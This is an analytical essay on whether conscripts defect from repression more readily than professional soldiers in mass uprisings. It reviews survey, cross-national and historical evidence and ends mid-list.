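# Conscripts, Professional Soldiers and Defection in Uprisings, and What Automating Conscripts' Jobs Would Change

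## Conscripts, professional soldiers and the kinds of defection

During a mass uprising, a government depends on soldiers and police who will carry out orders to disperse, arrest or shoot protesters. Defection is any withdrawal of that service, by single soldiers or by whole units. Researchers dispute the common belief that conscripts defect more readily than career soldiers, and recent data on individual protest events do not support it. The belief rests on the idea that conscripts come from the same families as the crowd, go home after a year or two and have no career to protect. Armies have begun to automate some of conscripts' work, and if that continues, some states could do without conscripts and keep a smaller, professional force. Whether protesters would find such a force harder to win over depends a good deal on whether conscripts do defect more readily, and why.

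### Who counts as a conscript

A conscript is a person legally required to serve in the armed forces, usually for one to two years and little pay. A professional soldier is a volunteer who serves for pay, either on a contract of several years or as a career. The term includes sergeants and officers who stay for decades. *The Professionalisation of The Armed Forces* (Hutton, Milo and Santana, 2021) notes that Western publics have come to think of combat as a job for a few professionals, although some European countries still conscript.

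Armies with a draft have a conscript layer of short-service soldiers in the lower ranks and a professional core of officers, sergeants and contract soldiers, because somebody has to train and command each new intake. The mix varies a lot. Russia's two conscription decrees of 2025 called up 160,000 men in the spring and 135,000 in the autumn, each for a year. That is roughly one soldier in five of an authorised strength of 1.5 million, but the real share is uncertain because outsiders do not know how many contract soldiers are actually serving. Egypt's army relies much more on its draft. *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (Tófalvi 2013) gave it 280,000 to 340,000 conscripts in 2011, but that range looks like the strength of the whole army, career soldiers included. The usual estimate is 190,000 to 220,000 conscripts out of a total of that size, or about two soldiers in three. Studies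 that compare many countries often code each army simply as "conscript" or "voluntary", as Tófalvi's did, which puts Russia and Egypt in the same category.

Conscription, a rule about how people enter the army, is also easy to confuse with the military participation rate, the share of a country's population that serves in its armed forces. Suppose two countries each have ten million people. One drafts 20,000 men a year by lottery, for a year each, and employs 10,000 professionals, so its participation rate is 0.3 percent. The other has no draft but employs 100,000 volunteers, so its rate is 1 percent. At any given moment, a protester in the volunteer country is about three times as likely to have a soldier in the family.

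The participation rate is also incomplete because it leaves out turnover. Over twenty years, 400,000 men serve in the lottery country's army, while an army of 20,000 soldiers on twenty-year careers would be mostly the same men throughout. Tófalvi cites a turnover figure of this kind for Egypt, an older estimate that military service affected 12.3 percent of young men each year. She thought it mattered because most of the protesters of 2011 came from the same age group.

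### The forces a ruler can send

Regular soldiers are seldom the first forces a crowd meets. Most states start with ordinary police, then send riot police, who have shields, gas and training in crowd control. Many also keep interior troops or a gendarmerie, militarised forces that usually answer to the interior ministry. Some rulers add a guard corps outside the army's chain of command, which scholars call a type of parallel force. The regular army comes last, with the heaviest weapons and often the least practice in handling crowds. The ruler's decision to send a given force to a protest, called deployment, therefore comes before any soldier's decision whether to fire.

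In January 1917 a tsarist government commission under General Khabalov, the military commander of Petrograd, finished a plan for crushing an insurrection in the capital that set out such a sequence. According to Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution*, the police were to act alone at first, then Cossack cavalry would come out with whips, and only in real necessity would troops use rifles and machine guns. The garrison had about 150,000 men on paper, but the planners counted on only some ten thousand of them, together with 3,500 police, and put particular hope in the military training schools. When strikes broke out on 23 February (by the calendar then in use), Khabalov followed the plan nearly to the day. Trotsky is a partisan source who was in New York that month and wrote afterwards as a leader of the revolution that followed, but his account makes the government look better prepared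 than a hostile writer needed to.

Tunisia had a similar arrangement decades later. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, describes an interior ministry with its own large apparatus for internal control, and an army that the government called in only when an uprising overwhelmed the militarised police.

Conscripts can turn up at any point in this sequence. The rank and file of Egypt's riot police, the Central Security Forces, are conscripts, and South Korea used conscripts for riot duty until it phased out its conscript police in 2023. So we cannot tell who will face the crowd just from knowing that a country drafts its army.

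### What soldiers do when they stop serving

Soldiers can fail a ruler in several ways, and the differences matter because a ruler can survive some of them for a long time.

- Refusal: the soldier stays in the ranks but does not carry out an order to repress. He may say no openly, or he may shirk by aiming high or failing to see what is in front of him. On 24 February 1917, in a story that Trotsky took from a workers' leader, officers charged their horses through a crowd of 2,500 strikers in Petrograd. Their Cossacks followed in a thin ribbon through the gap that the officers had made, some of them smiling, and dispersed nobody.
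- Desertion: the soldier leaves the force and does not join the other side. One man can do this on his own, without telling anyone.
- Side-switching: a soldier or a whole unit joins the opposition, often with weapons.
- Withdrawal of support by the high command: the generals tell the ruler, or the public, that the army will not act for him. The army itself stays whole, and every private in it may be obeying orders.
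- Coup: officers use force, or the threat of it, to remove the ruler. Dworschak separates coups from other defection on several grounds. Plotters need far more coordination than defectors do, they strike at the centre of power, they can act when there is no uprising at all, and they usually want to keep the army's structure and their own ranks within it.

Historians also use the term mutiny for a collective revolt in which soldiers stay in the army and confront their superiors, often over pay or conditions. A mutiny can change from one kind of defection to another within hours. At about two in the afternoon on 26 February 1917, workers ran to the barracks of the Pavlovsky regiment with the news that soldiers wearing its uniform had fired on demonstrators. By six o'clock a non-commissioned officer had led one company out of barracks without permission to call back the regiment's training squad,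 and on the way the men shot at mounted police. By night other troops had surrounded them, and nineteen were under arrest.

A conscript, like any private, can refuse orders, desert or join a small group that switches sides. Withdrawal by the high command and coups are decided by officers, who are professionals in nearly every army, with or without a draft. The rank and file still influence those decisions indirectly. Dworschak cites research suggesting that commanders avoid ordering deployments that might split their force, so a general may refuse before anyone has asked the soldiers to shoot.

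Researchers use these words inconsistently, so a reader comparing their results has to check how each study defines them. Dworschak reserves "defection" for soldiers who leave the state's forces and side with the opposition, which is side-switching in the terms above. Tófalvi prefers "disloyalty" as the general term and ranks its forms from quiet noncompliance up to sedition. Dworschak gives Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 as prime examples of defection by his narrow definition, yet neither army broke away from the state. Both armies stayed united under their generals and stopped protecting the president, which looks much more like withdrawal by the high command.

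The same soldiers can also obey at one time and defect at another. *Mutiny amid Repression*, a history of the Russian army in the revolution of 1905, describes the same conscripts alternating between shooting civilians and mutinying. They suppressed protest from January to October 1905, mutinied from late October into December, shot civilians again that month, mutinied once more from May to July 1906 and then abruptly stopped. The army had 211 mutinies between 17 October and 31 December 1905. The soldiers' own immediate situation did not change enough to explain two full cycles in ten months. They were also conscripts throughout, so conscription alone cannot explain when they mutinied.

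### Which kinds follow which campaigns

The best evidence on what sets off each kind comes from *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025). Earlier researchers had argued that nonviolent campaigns win over more of the security forces than violent ones do, but the statistical support was thin and mixed. Dahl and colleagues suspected this was because those studies had lumped all kinds of disloyalty together, so they analysed each kind separately. They found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to set off large-scale shifts of loyalty in the form of shirking, public criticism of the regime or support for the campaign, and withdrawal of support for the regime. Desertion and side-switching were more likely when the campaign was violent.

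They explain the pattern by the risks each option carries for the soldier. A soldier facing an armed rebellion may die if he stays, so he has a clear reason to leave, and the rebels can offer him a place to go and a unit to join. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd is in much less danger. His problem is the order to hurt people, and he can often avoid obeying it without giving up his pay or risking punishment for desertion.

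Part of the link between violence and side-switching could exist because side-switching makes campaigns violent. Soldiers who switch sides bring rifles with them, and a peaceful campaign that gains enough of them may become an armed one. The comparison is also between types of campaign, so it does not show whether conscripts and professionals respond to them differently. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, have since published a dataset that should help other researchers to check.

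For the belief about conscripts, this result shifts attention to soldiers who do the job badly and commanders who stop backing the ruler. In a mostly peaceful uprising, both are likelier than soldiers climbing down from their tanks to join the crowd, which is what most people picture.

### Why defection matters

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan helped make defection central to the study of protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and estimated that about 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Defection was a large part of their explanation. As Tófalvi summarises it, nonviolent campaigns attract more participants, which makes soldiers more likely to have social ties to someone in the crowd.

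*Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) again reports that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with the protesters. But Dahl et al. (2021) argue that movements choose their tactics according to how many people they can mobilise and what they expect to work. A movement that can mobilise many people may choose nonviolence and also win because of its size, in which case its success would be wrongly attributed to nonviolence.

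Timing also makes it hard to measure how much defection contributes to an uprising's success. Soldiers do not like to be on the losing side, and Dworschak reviews work suggesting that defections surge once the government looks doomed, as in East Germany in 1989 after Gorbachev declined to step in. Some defections would then result from the regime's collapse, and they would be correlated with victory even if they had changed nothing. Defection still seems to matter, since Petrograd's garrison went over on 27 February 1917 and the monarchy fell within days.

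Not every kind of defection helps protesters. Neu (2021) notes that coups typically end in military rule and repression, whereas defections to a nonviolent movement have often been crucial to its success.

### Where the idea about conscripts came from

Trotsky held that unarmed masses cannot defeat a large, disciplined and well-led army, so every revolution depends at some point on a break in the army's mood. He recalled that revolutionaries before February 1917 had discussed whether a wartime reservist was really so formidable, since he was nothing like an old soldier of the regular army. This is an early form of the idea that long-service troops are safer for a ruler. It is not quite a contrast between conscripts and volunteers, because Russia's peacetime regulars were mostly conscripts too, who had served for three years or more. The Petrograd reservists lacked training and time in the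 ranks.

His evidence is mixed. On 26 February, when the troops received strict orders to shoot, most of those who fired came from the training squads, the regimental schools for non-commissioned officers, whose members had some future in the army. That fits the idea, but the Cossacks do not. They were conservative property owners, proud of their status, with a long record of putting down revolts, yet Trotsky thought the army began to break among them. His explanation was that commanders had repeatedly sent them against the people, so they were the first to be tested and were sick of it.

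The British writer Katharine Chorley compared many past revolutions in *Armies and the art of revolution* (1943) and concluded that the position of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolutionary movement succeeds. A critic in The Spectator's *Armies and Revolutions* (1944) called this pioneer work but noted that she relied on secondary sources. Chorley ended by asking how a free society could build armed forces that would not clash with its own progress. The critic replied that armies have to be efficient as well as safe. A government choosing between a draft and a professional force still has to weigh both.

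Thirty years later Russell (1974), in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force*, compared seven successful rebellions with seven failed ones, including a success (1959) and a failure (1912) in Cuba. She showed that a regime could defeat a rebellion only if its military and police held together and it used them effectively. As Tófalvi points out, she did not examine what made them loyal or disloyal. The belief that conscripts are less loyal offers an explanation. The historian Childs (2011) argues that conscripts are civilians serving for a fixed term who rarely absorb the military ethos completely, so contact with civilians easily undoes their discipline. Tófalvi adds that volunteers depend on the military for their livelihood and career. Her test on 48 movements for regime change between 1990 and 2012 linked conscription to disloyalty, but later researchers with finer data have not found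 the same.

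## Why a conscript might refuse when a career soldier obeys

People who expect conscripts to refuse usually point to their low pay, low rank, short service, family ties and lack of riot training. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all describe a typical conscript, but only some of them depend on conscription. A volunteer private also has low rank, and a conscript in the riot police may be well trained. Each reason also predicts something different about which soldiers will refuse and when, so researchers can in principle tell them apart.

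### Selection

A draft brings in people who did not choose the army. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, follows earlier scholars in expecting career soldiers to come more often from people willing to join the regime. If selection explains the gap between conscripts and volunteers, the gap should exist on their first day in uniform and stay about the same afterwards. It should also depend on the rules of the draft. A lottery with few exemptions takes more young men who would otherwise be protesting than a draft that excuses university students does.

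US figures give a rough idea of how strongly volunteering filters out people who object to fighting. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, the Army has received a dozen or fewer applications for conscientious objector status per year since 2019, and fewer than 75 in any year since 2001. During the Vietnam War, when the US had a draft, about 170,000 men received conscientious objector deferments. The counts are not directly comparable, because today's applicants are already soldiers, while a deferment generally kept a man out of the army. The draft therefore also screened out many of the people most likely to refuse an order.

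Volunteers may not be especially loyal either. Cohn and Toronto, in *Markets and Manpower*, compared 99 countries over 40 years and found that states with more regulated labour markets were more likely to conscript. This suggests that states tend to rely on volunteers where they can hire them much as other employers hire workers. We learn little about someone's politics if he enlists because the army pays better than the local factory.

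### Ties to family and friends

A conscript who serves for a year keeps most of his civilian friendships, whereas a career soldier's ties to civilians tend to weaken over time. If this explains why conscripts are more likely to refuse orders, refusal should become less likely with each year of service, whether or not the soldier volunteered. A first-year volunteer should therefore behave much like a conscript.

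Activists reason this way. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, quote the Tunisian activist Yassine Ayari, who said of his country's soldiers in 2011, "They are there just for a year, it is not their job." Their experiment found that Algerian civilians made the same inference, but civilians' expectations are not evidence of how conscripts behave.

The argument also depends on the conscript staying in touch with home while he serves. Bove (2022), in *Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, points out that conscription isolates young people from society for several months, at an age when this could shape their attitudes to the state. A recruit confined to barracks may have less contact with his family than a sergeant who lives in town with his wife and children.

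Soldiers' ties to civilians should matter in a large volunteer army too, so Margulies and Johnson (2025, *Divided loyalty*) measured the military participation rate, the share of the population in the military, separately from conscription. Across more than 36,000 protest-days, they found weak evidence that soldiers were less violent where this rate was higher, and no evidence that conscription was linked to less violence.

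### Pay, training and rank

Conscripts earn little and have no pension to lose by refusing orders. If soldiers obey for financial reasons, career soldiers should become more reliable as they get closer to their pensions, and a ruler could make conscripts more reliable by promising them good jobs after discharge.

But a career soldier has a financial reason to save the ruler only if he expects the next government to take away his salary. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that competent militaries often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to rescue a dictator from an uprising. They become loyal mainly when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite. On this view, a well-paid professional army might readily stand aside if the protesters are moderate.

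If training explains the difference between conscripts and career soldiers, conscripts trained as riot police should repress as readily as professionals, and a career tank crew that has never practised crowd control should hesitate about as much as a conscript one. It is also unclear whether a lack of training leads to restraint. A frightened soldier with a rifle and no other way to stop a crowd may shoot where trained police would hold their line.

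Rank is the hardest cause to separate from conscription, because nearly all conscripts hold low ranks. Grewal cites the political scientist Hicham Bou Nassif, who argues that when a ruler buys an army's loyalty with money and influence, most of the benefit goes to the top ranks. The lower ranks therefore have less reason to shoot protesters for him. If that is the main cause, volunteer privates should refuse about as often as conscript privates, and ending the draft would help a ruler little, because a professional army still has privates.

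### Reasons for a conscript to obey

The typical conscript is also about twenty years old and supervised by a sergeant for most of the day. He cannot resign. He may know little about the protest beyond what his officers tell him. In 1917 the Pavlovsky soldiers heard about the shooting from workers.

A conscript who openly refuses an order can also lose much more than his pay. In January 2026, Fox News' *Iranian soldier sentenced to death for refusing to fire on protesters* reported a claim by the Iran Human Rights Society that the authorities had condemned a young soldier named Javid Khales to death after he refused an order to shoot. The claim comes from one rights group, and the article does not say whether Khales was a conscript. If the claim is true, a soldier with no career to protect could also face a death sentence for open refusal.

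Soldiers also watch each other. Grewal draws on research that treats repression as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. A private who refuses alone goes to prison, but he may be safe if his whole battalion refuses with him. A conscript two months into his service probably does not know which of his comrades he can trust. This suggests that conscripts will mostly shirk quietly, and that open refusals will be rare at first but spread quickly once a few become visible. That is a guess about timing, though, and is weak evidence on whether conscripts refuse more than volunteers overall.

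### Reasons for a career soldier to refuse

Career soldiers may have professional or legal reasons to refuse that conscripts would be less likely to think of. The best-documented example is Xu Qinxian, who joined the Chinese army in December 1950 and commanded its 38th Group Army in May 1989, when the leadership decided to send troops against the protests in Beijing. He was court-martialed on 17 March 1990, according to a leaked video described in Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025).

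Xu's reasons appear in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his trial. On 18 May his superiors told him to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital, armed, by 20 May. He asked what "other weapons" meant, and they told him heavy machine guns. He replied that this was a mass political movement, that the leadership should resolve it by political means, and that the police should be enough if force was needed. He suggested that the Politburo and other top bodies discuss the matter properly first, and said the national legislature could too. He also said that the battle lines are clear in combat, but here good and bad people were mixed together.

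Xu then telephoned the order to the political commissar of his army, the 38th, and declined to take part himself. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he was personally unwilling, and the 38th went to Beijing without him. Because he was defending himself before a military court, he had an incentive to make his refusal sound as narrow as possible. Even so, he had served for 38 years and had far more to lose than any private. Most of the objections he described were an experienced officer's judgements about how the leadership had reached its decision and whether a field army was the right tool.

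Opinion data from the US, whose forces are all volunteers, point the same way. UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty service members, and 80 percent understood that they had a duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even against orders (UMass Amherst 2025). Without prompting, 26 percent said they would disobey an order to harm civilians (Asia Times 2025). Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, called it a "murkier question" whether they would really disobey (quoted in UMass Amherst, *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*). The poll also included no conscripts for comparison. It does show that volunteers can recognise an unlawful order, which simple accounts of obedient professionals tend to leave out.

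### The Algerian uprising of 2019–20

Researchers can very rarely question soldiers during a mass uprising. Grewal did so in Algeria, where the army has dominated politics since independence. The army killed hundreds of people while crushing protests in 1988. In 1992 it cancelled elections that an Islamist party was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people.

The Hirak ("movement") protests began on 22 February 2019 against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whom a stroke had left almost fully paralysed. On 26 March the army chief of staff, Ahmed Gaid Salah, called for his removal on medical grounds. On 2 April Gaid Salah demanded his immediate removal, and Bouteflika resigned two hours later. The protests continued every Friday for almost another year, with protesters now demanding an end to the whole system, including the generals' role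 in it.

Algeria's regime never sent the regular army against the protesters. The gendarmerie blocked travel into the capital in September 2019, and the police arrested hundreds of people, mostly away from the marches. Only one protester died in a year. The high command withdrew its support from the president and then held back. No soldier refused an order to shoot, because nobody gave one. Many observers still credited the conscripts for the restraint, since Algeria requires twelve months' service of men from the age of 19.

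### How Grewal reached the soldiers

An in-person survey was not possible, so Grewal bought Facebook advertisements inviting Algerians to take an academic survey about politics. One went to all 19 million Algerian users, and another, with a picture of the military, went to the 1.8 million whom Facebook classed as interested in the military. Between April 2019 and February 2020, 18,744 people completed the survey for less than a dollar of phone credit, and 3,993 of them said they had military experience.

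Some of them may have been lying, so Grewal asked which rank is higher, sergeant or corporal, and dropped those who got it wrong. He also dropped people who gave inconsistent answers, such as claiming to be both conscripts and officers, and 716 who gave no rank. This left 2,235 respondents: 680 soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 senior officers. Conscripts made up 43 percent of the soldiers and non-commissioned officers.

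The filters help, but impostors could still pass them. About 37 percent of civilians got the question about ranks right, compared with 72 percent of the self-described military. Grewal thinks the likeliest impostors were men who had evaded the draft and now claimed to have served, and most of them would have been counted as conscripts.

Grewal's main question was whether the military would agree or refuse if military personnel received orders to repress the protesters. Of the respondents, 73.5 percent said it would refuse, 10.5 percent said it would agree, and the rest were neutral. Grewal asked about "the military" because a soldier may not dare to reveal his own intentions, and because soldiers decide partly by what they expect others to do. However, everyone answered after Gaid Salah had publicly turned against Bouteflika, so to some extent they may have been describing a choice the army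 had already made.

### What the chant did

For the first four and a half months, the survey included an experiment with 1,659 of these respondents. Grewal randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four groups that each read a short factual text before the main question. One text reminded them of the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers, which 99 percent of them already knew.

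Across all respondents, the reminder had no clear effect. But it raised expected restraint by about 10 percentage points among conscripts and lowered it by about 8 among volunteers. Grewal suggests that the chant made conscripts think about how similar they were to the crowd, and volunteers about how different they were.

Neither figure is precise, as we should expect from small groups. If conscripts made up the same share of every group, only about 110 of them read the chant. In the supplementary tables, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly minus 1 to plus 20 points for conscripts and from about minus 15 to zero for volunteers. The evidence for a difference between conscripts and volunteers is much stronger. That difference is about 17 points, with an interval of 6 to 28.

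Random assignment lets us attribute the change among conscripts to the reminder. It does not show that conscription caused the difference between conscripts and volunteers, because people were not randomly assigned to be conscripts. The volunteers include every officer in the sample, so part of that difference could come from rank.

A bigger problem with applying the result to real protests is that two-thirds of the respondents had already left the military. The reminder's effect was about 14 points lower among those still serving, and the point estimate for them is negative. Grewal attributes the difference to veterans finding the chant more convincing once they are back in civilian life. The comparison pools conscripts with volunteers, so it does not show the reaction of serving conscripts, who are the ones who would face a crowd.

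### Why conscription alone made no difference

Without the reminder, conscripts were no more likely than volunteers to expect restraint, and in some supplementary models they were slightly less likely. Grewal found this surprising because earlier research had linked conscription to defection globally and in Algeria. He suspects that the sample is responsible, because the poorest conscripts have no internet access and could not take part. He thinks they are the most frustrated and the most likely to desert.

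He may be right, since the sample seems to have too few ordinary soldiers. But he also argues that including more poor respondents would not change his other results much, because those results hardly varied with income or education. Both claims can be true, because his checks did not cover the effect of conscription itself. We cannot tell from the survey how the people it missed would have answered.

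I'd put more weight on the wording of the question.

A conscript and a volunteer who answer the survey question are both predicting what the same army would do. If both are well informed, they should give the same answer, even if conscripts are much more likely to refuse. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the belief that conscripts refuse more often, and the survey as a whole tests that belief less directly than it seems to.

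### Rank and interests in the same survey

In another of the four texts, respondents read that opposition figures had called for democratic control over the armed forces. Reading it lowered expected restraint by about 11 points among officers and non-commissioned officers, and had no effect on ordinary soldiers. This difference between ranks fits the argument about who has something to lose.

*Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019), an earlier report on the same survey, found a similar split in sympathy for the protests. About 80 to 90 percent of soldiers, non-commissioned officers and junior officers supported them, nearly as high a share as among the protesters themselves, while support among senior officers was 20 to 30 points lower. Despite their lower support, senior officers in the later analysis were, if anything, slightly more likely than others to expect restraint,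 although there were only 70 of them.

Other factors had effects as large as the chant's. Respondents who saw the protests as completely nonviolent were about 10 points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was about 35 points. Respondents who now opposed the 1992 coup were about 5 points more likely to expect restraint. Reminding respondents that Russia, the army's main arms supplier, backed the regime lowered expected restraint by about 7 points, and reminding them of United Nations support for the protests had no effect.

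### Which causes have direct evidence

Experiments with soldiers support only one advantage of conscripts over career soldiers, which is that they respond better to protesters' appeals. This evidence comes from one country and concerns expectations rather than observed behavior. It could be explained equally well by conscripts being less drawn to military life or by their having relatives among the protesters.

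The argument about interests has some experimental support, but for differences between ranks. Training in repression and the time left until discharge are also plausible causes, but the Algerian survey did not test them. Nor did it test fear of punishment or poor information, which are plausible influences too but would make conscripts more obedient. Refusal on professional grounds does happen, as Xu's case shows, but one general and an opinion poll are not enough to establish how often.

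To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare first-year conscript and volunteer privates in the same units and under the same orders. Both groups would have similar training and about equally fresh ties to home, so any remaining gap in refusals would probably come from selection or from what each group stood to lose.

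## What cross-national studies find, and why they disagree

Without such a comparison inside one army, researchers have compared countries that draft their soldiers with countries that hire them. The two studies that do this most directly seem to disagree. Cebul and Grewal found that in countries with conscription, nonviolent campaigns begin more often and defection is more common. Margulies and Johnson found that conscript armies are no less violent towards protesters than volunteer armies. Both results could be true, because Cebul and Grewal mostly studied whether people protest, while Margulies and Johnson studied what soldiers do on a given day.

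### How often campaigns begin

Cebul and Grewal treated each country in each year from 1945 to 2013 as a separate observation, called a country-year. For each one, they needed to know whether the country had conscription and whether a nonviolent campaign began there that year. They took conscription data compiled by the political scientist Nathan Toronto and extended it to 2013 to match the years covered by Erica Chenoweth and Christopher Shay's list of campaigns.

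One cross-national study found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a campaign would begin in a given year. The estimate allows for other factors that researchers think affect how states recruit soldiers and when people mobilise.

Doubling the risk of a rare event leaves it small in any one year, but the difference adds up over time. Suppose that a new campaign has a 1 percent chance of starting each year in a country without conscription (an invented figure) and a 2 percent chance in a similar country with it. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one campaign is about 18 percent in the first country and 33 percent in the second, which matters to a ruler who hopes to stay in power that long.

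Their explanation is that a draft makes activists more willing to organise a march, because activists believe that conscripts will hold their fire. Outsiders can't easily observe some of the things that affect whether soldiers will shoot, such as what the generals privately think of the ruler, but anyone can see whether the country has a draft. The explanation can hold even if the belief about conscripts is false, as long as it is common.

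Conscription was also associated with larger protests, more defection by security forces and greater campaign success. Cebul and Grewal present evidence that activists who face conscript armies choose nonviolent methods over armed ones.

The choice of methods counts against the rival explanation that a draft simply makes people angry. Novikov, in a thesis on unrest in Russia around the revolution of 1905, places conscription among the state policies that can provoke a backlash, and argues that exposure to a foreign war can bring large numbers of people into a revolution. If anger at the draft explained Cebul and Grewal's result, we would expect countries with conscription to have more armed rebellions as well as more peaceful campaigns. This doesn't completely rule out the anger explanation, because a country with a draft often has a big army, and angry people may avoid an armed rebellion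 they would lose.

### Reminding Algerians about conscription

To test whether people reason this way, Cebul and Grewal ran an online survey experiment with Algerians during the protests of 2019. They reminded some respondents that Algeria's army consists largely of conscripts. Those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest.

The reminder seems to have made people distinguish between officers and ordinary soldiers. The Algerian respondents thought commanders might want to defend the regime, but that conscripts would identify with the protesters and resist orders to repress them. They expected the generals to have trouble using the army, but did not conclude that the army as an institution was on their side.

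This is good evidence about the reminder but weaker evidence for the rest of the chain, because the experiment did not separately vary how much repression people expected. Someone who reads about conscripts may also think of his brother in uniform or his own year in the barracks, and feel more like protesting for that reason. Saying you are willing to protest is also much easier than protesting.

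In the survey of Algerian military personnel in the same uprising, conscripts were no more likely than volunteers to expect restraint unless they had read the protesters' chant. Civilians may therefore attach more importance to conscription than soldiers do.

### What soldiers did on 36,000 protest-days

Margulies and Johnson used a much smaller unit, the protest-day. They took their cases from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a dataset of political events that software extracts from news reports. They found more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, or about eleven per country per year, and coded whether soldiers responded to each protest, and how.

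This let them test separately two ideas that studies of whole campaigns usually combine. If conscripts are reluctant to repress, a conscript army should be less violent when it meets a crowd, and a ruler who knows about this reluctance should be slower to send the army out. Margulies and Johnson found no evidence for either idea. Conscription made governments more likely to deploy soldiers against protesters.

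Margulies and Emily Stranger revisit these results in *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026), an article on the political science website Good Authority. They add that the regular army responded to only a small portion of the protests in the data, and that violence was quite likely when it did, whether the soldiers were conscripts or volunteers. They suggest that the regimes most willing to use the army at home may also be the most willing to accept violence, perhaps because the culture is more militarised, the state is weak, or its leaders can easily portray protesters as outsiders.

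There may also be a simpler, arithmetical reason. Suppose a study counts a day as violent if any soldier uses violence, and a commander sends out 100 soldiers who each decide independently whether to fire. If each volunteer has a 5 percent chance of firing, the chance that at least one fires is more than 99 percent. If each conscript has a 2 percent chance, it is still about 87 percent. The volunteers are two and a half times as likely to fire, but both armies would be recorded as violent on most days. Real soldiers watch each other, so the calculation is rough, but it shows that a yes-or-no measure of violence can hide a large difference between individual soldiers. The number of people killed might show more of that difference.

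There is weak evidence that soldiers are more restrained where the military participation rate is higher. Margulies and Stranger call it "highly contingent" and attribute it to small armies with a narrow social base being more violent than others, rather than to broad armies being more restrained.

If this finding is right, a state that replaced conscripts with machines would become more like the small armies that look more violent in these data, because its participation rate would fall unless it hired as many volunteers as it had drafted. The result is weak, but it is a more direct warning about automation than anything in the comparison between conscripts and volunteers.

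### Defection after an uprising has begun

In *The More Fragmented the Better*, Lutscher (2016) studied nonviolent uprisings that had already begun between 1975 and 2006. He tested whether fragmentation, meaning how far a ruler has divided his security forces into separate organisations, helped explain when part of those forces would defect. He used a probit regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

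One study found a U-shaped relationship between the number of "effective" armed organisations in a state and defection. Defection was unlikely in states with about two, and more likely where one organisation held nearly all the armed power or many shared it.

Researchers count the "effective" number of forces because a tiny palace guard doesn't balance a large army. The effective number is usually one divided by the sum of each force's squared share of total personnel. If an army and a guard corps have 100,000 personnel each, their shares are one half, so the effective number is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. An army of 180,000 with a guard of 20,000 gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which is close to having only one force.

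Lutscher argues that a ruler can use a second strong force to keep the first in check, and that this works best with about two forces. When there are many, each is a weaker check on the others and they have trouble acting together, so some take the opportunity to side with the protesters.

This finding concerns how rulers divide their forces, not how they recruit, so it doesn't tell us whether conscripts defect more. But it complicates any study of that question. Two countries might both draft their soldiers, while one has a single army and the other has an army and a guard corps of equal size. A study with a yes-or-no variable for conscription treats them as the same, but Lutscher's result implies that defection is more likely in the country with a single army. If states with conscription also tend to have more or fewer parallel forces than other states, a study that ignores those forces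 could attribute their effect to conscription. A study of parallel forces can make the opposite mistake if it ignores conscription. Dworschak, for example, studied specialised forces, and his main model controlled for wealth, military spending, coup risk and other factors, but not conscription.

### One set of protests, counted in different ways

The chance that soldiers use violence at a protest is the chance that the ruler deploys them, multiplied by the chance that they use violence once deployed. An invented example of two countries over twenty years, one with a conscript army and one with a volunteer army, shows how this could produce all the main results at once.

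| | Conscript army | Volunteer army |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns that began | 2 | 1 |
| Protest-days | 1,000 | 500 |
| Days on which the ruler deployed soldiers | 60 (6%) | 20 (4%) |
| Days on which soldiers used violence | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of violence once deployed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of violence per protest-day | 3% | 2% |

Cebul and Grewal would count the campaigns in this example and correctly conclude that conscription is associated with twice as many. Margulies and Johnson would find, also correctly, that the ruler deploys conscripts on a larger share of protest-days and that conscripts and volunteers are equally violent once deployed.

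The soldiers in the two countries behave identically. The conscript country has three times as many days of violence, 30 against 10, because it has twice as many protest-days and a deployment rate one and a half times as high. Someone who counted only days of violence might wrongly conclude that conscripts are three times as violent.

Now suppose that the conscripts are more reluctant than the volunteers. In both countries, 60 percent of the protest-days are in distant provinces and 40 percent are peaceful marches in the capital. Volunteers use violence on half the days they are sent out, in either place. Conscripts also do so on half their days in the provinces, where they see the protesters as strangers, but in the capital they would do so on only one day in ten. Their ruler knows this, so he sends them to 60 of the 600 provincial protest-days and leaves the capital to the riot police.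 The volunteers are sent to 4 percent of the protest-days in each place.

Every number in the table stays the same, even though the conscripts are now much less willing to repress a crowd in the capital. Their reluctance would show only if the police lost control there and the ruler had to send the army. Over twenty such days, conscripts would use violence on two and volunteers on ten.

So a finding that conscripts and volunteers are equally violent once deployed applies only to the protests to which rulers choose to send them. This limit is important, but it shouldn't be used to defend the belief that conscripts refuse against all contrary evidence. If rulers generally feared that their conscripts would refuse, we would expect them to deploy conscripts less, but Margulies and Johnson found that they deploy them more. The example is consistent with that finding only because its ruler uses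 his conscripts very often in the provinces.

There are at least three other ways to explain the higher rate of deployment.

- Protests are larger in countries with conscription, according to Cebul and Grewal, so the police may need help more often.
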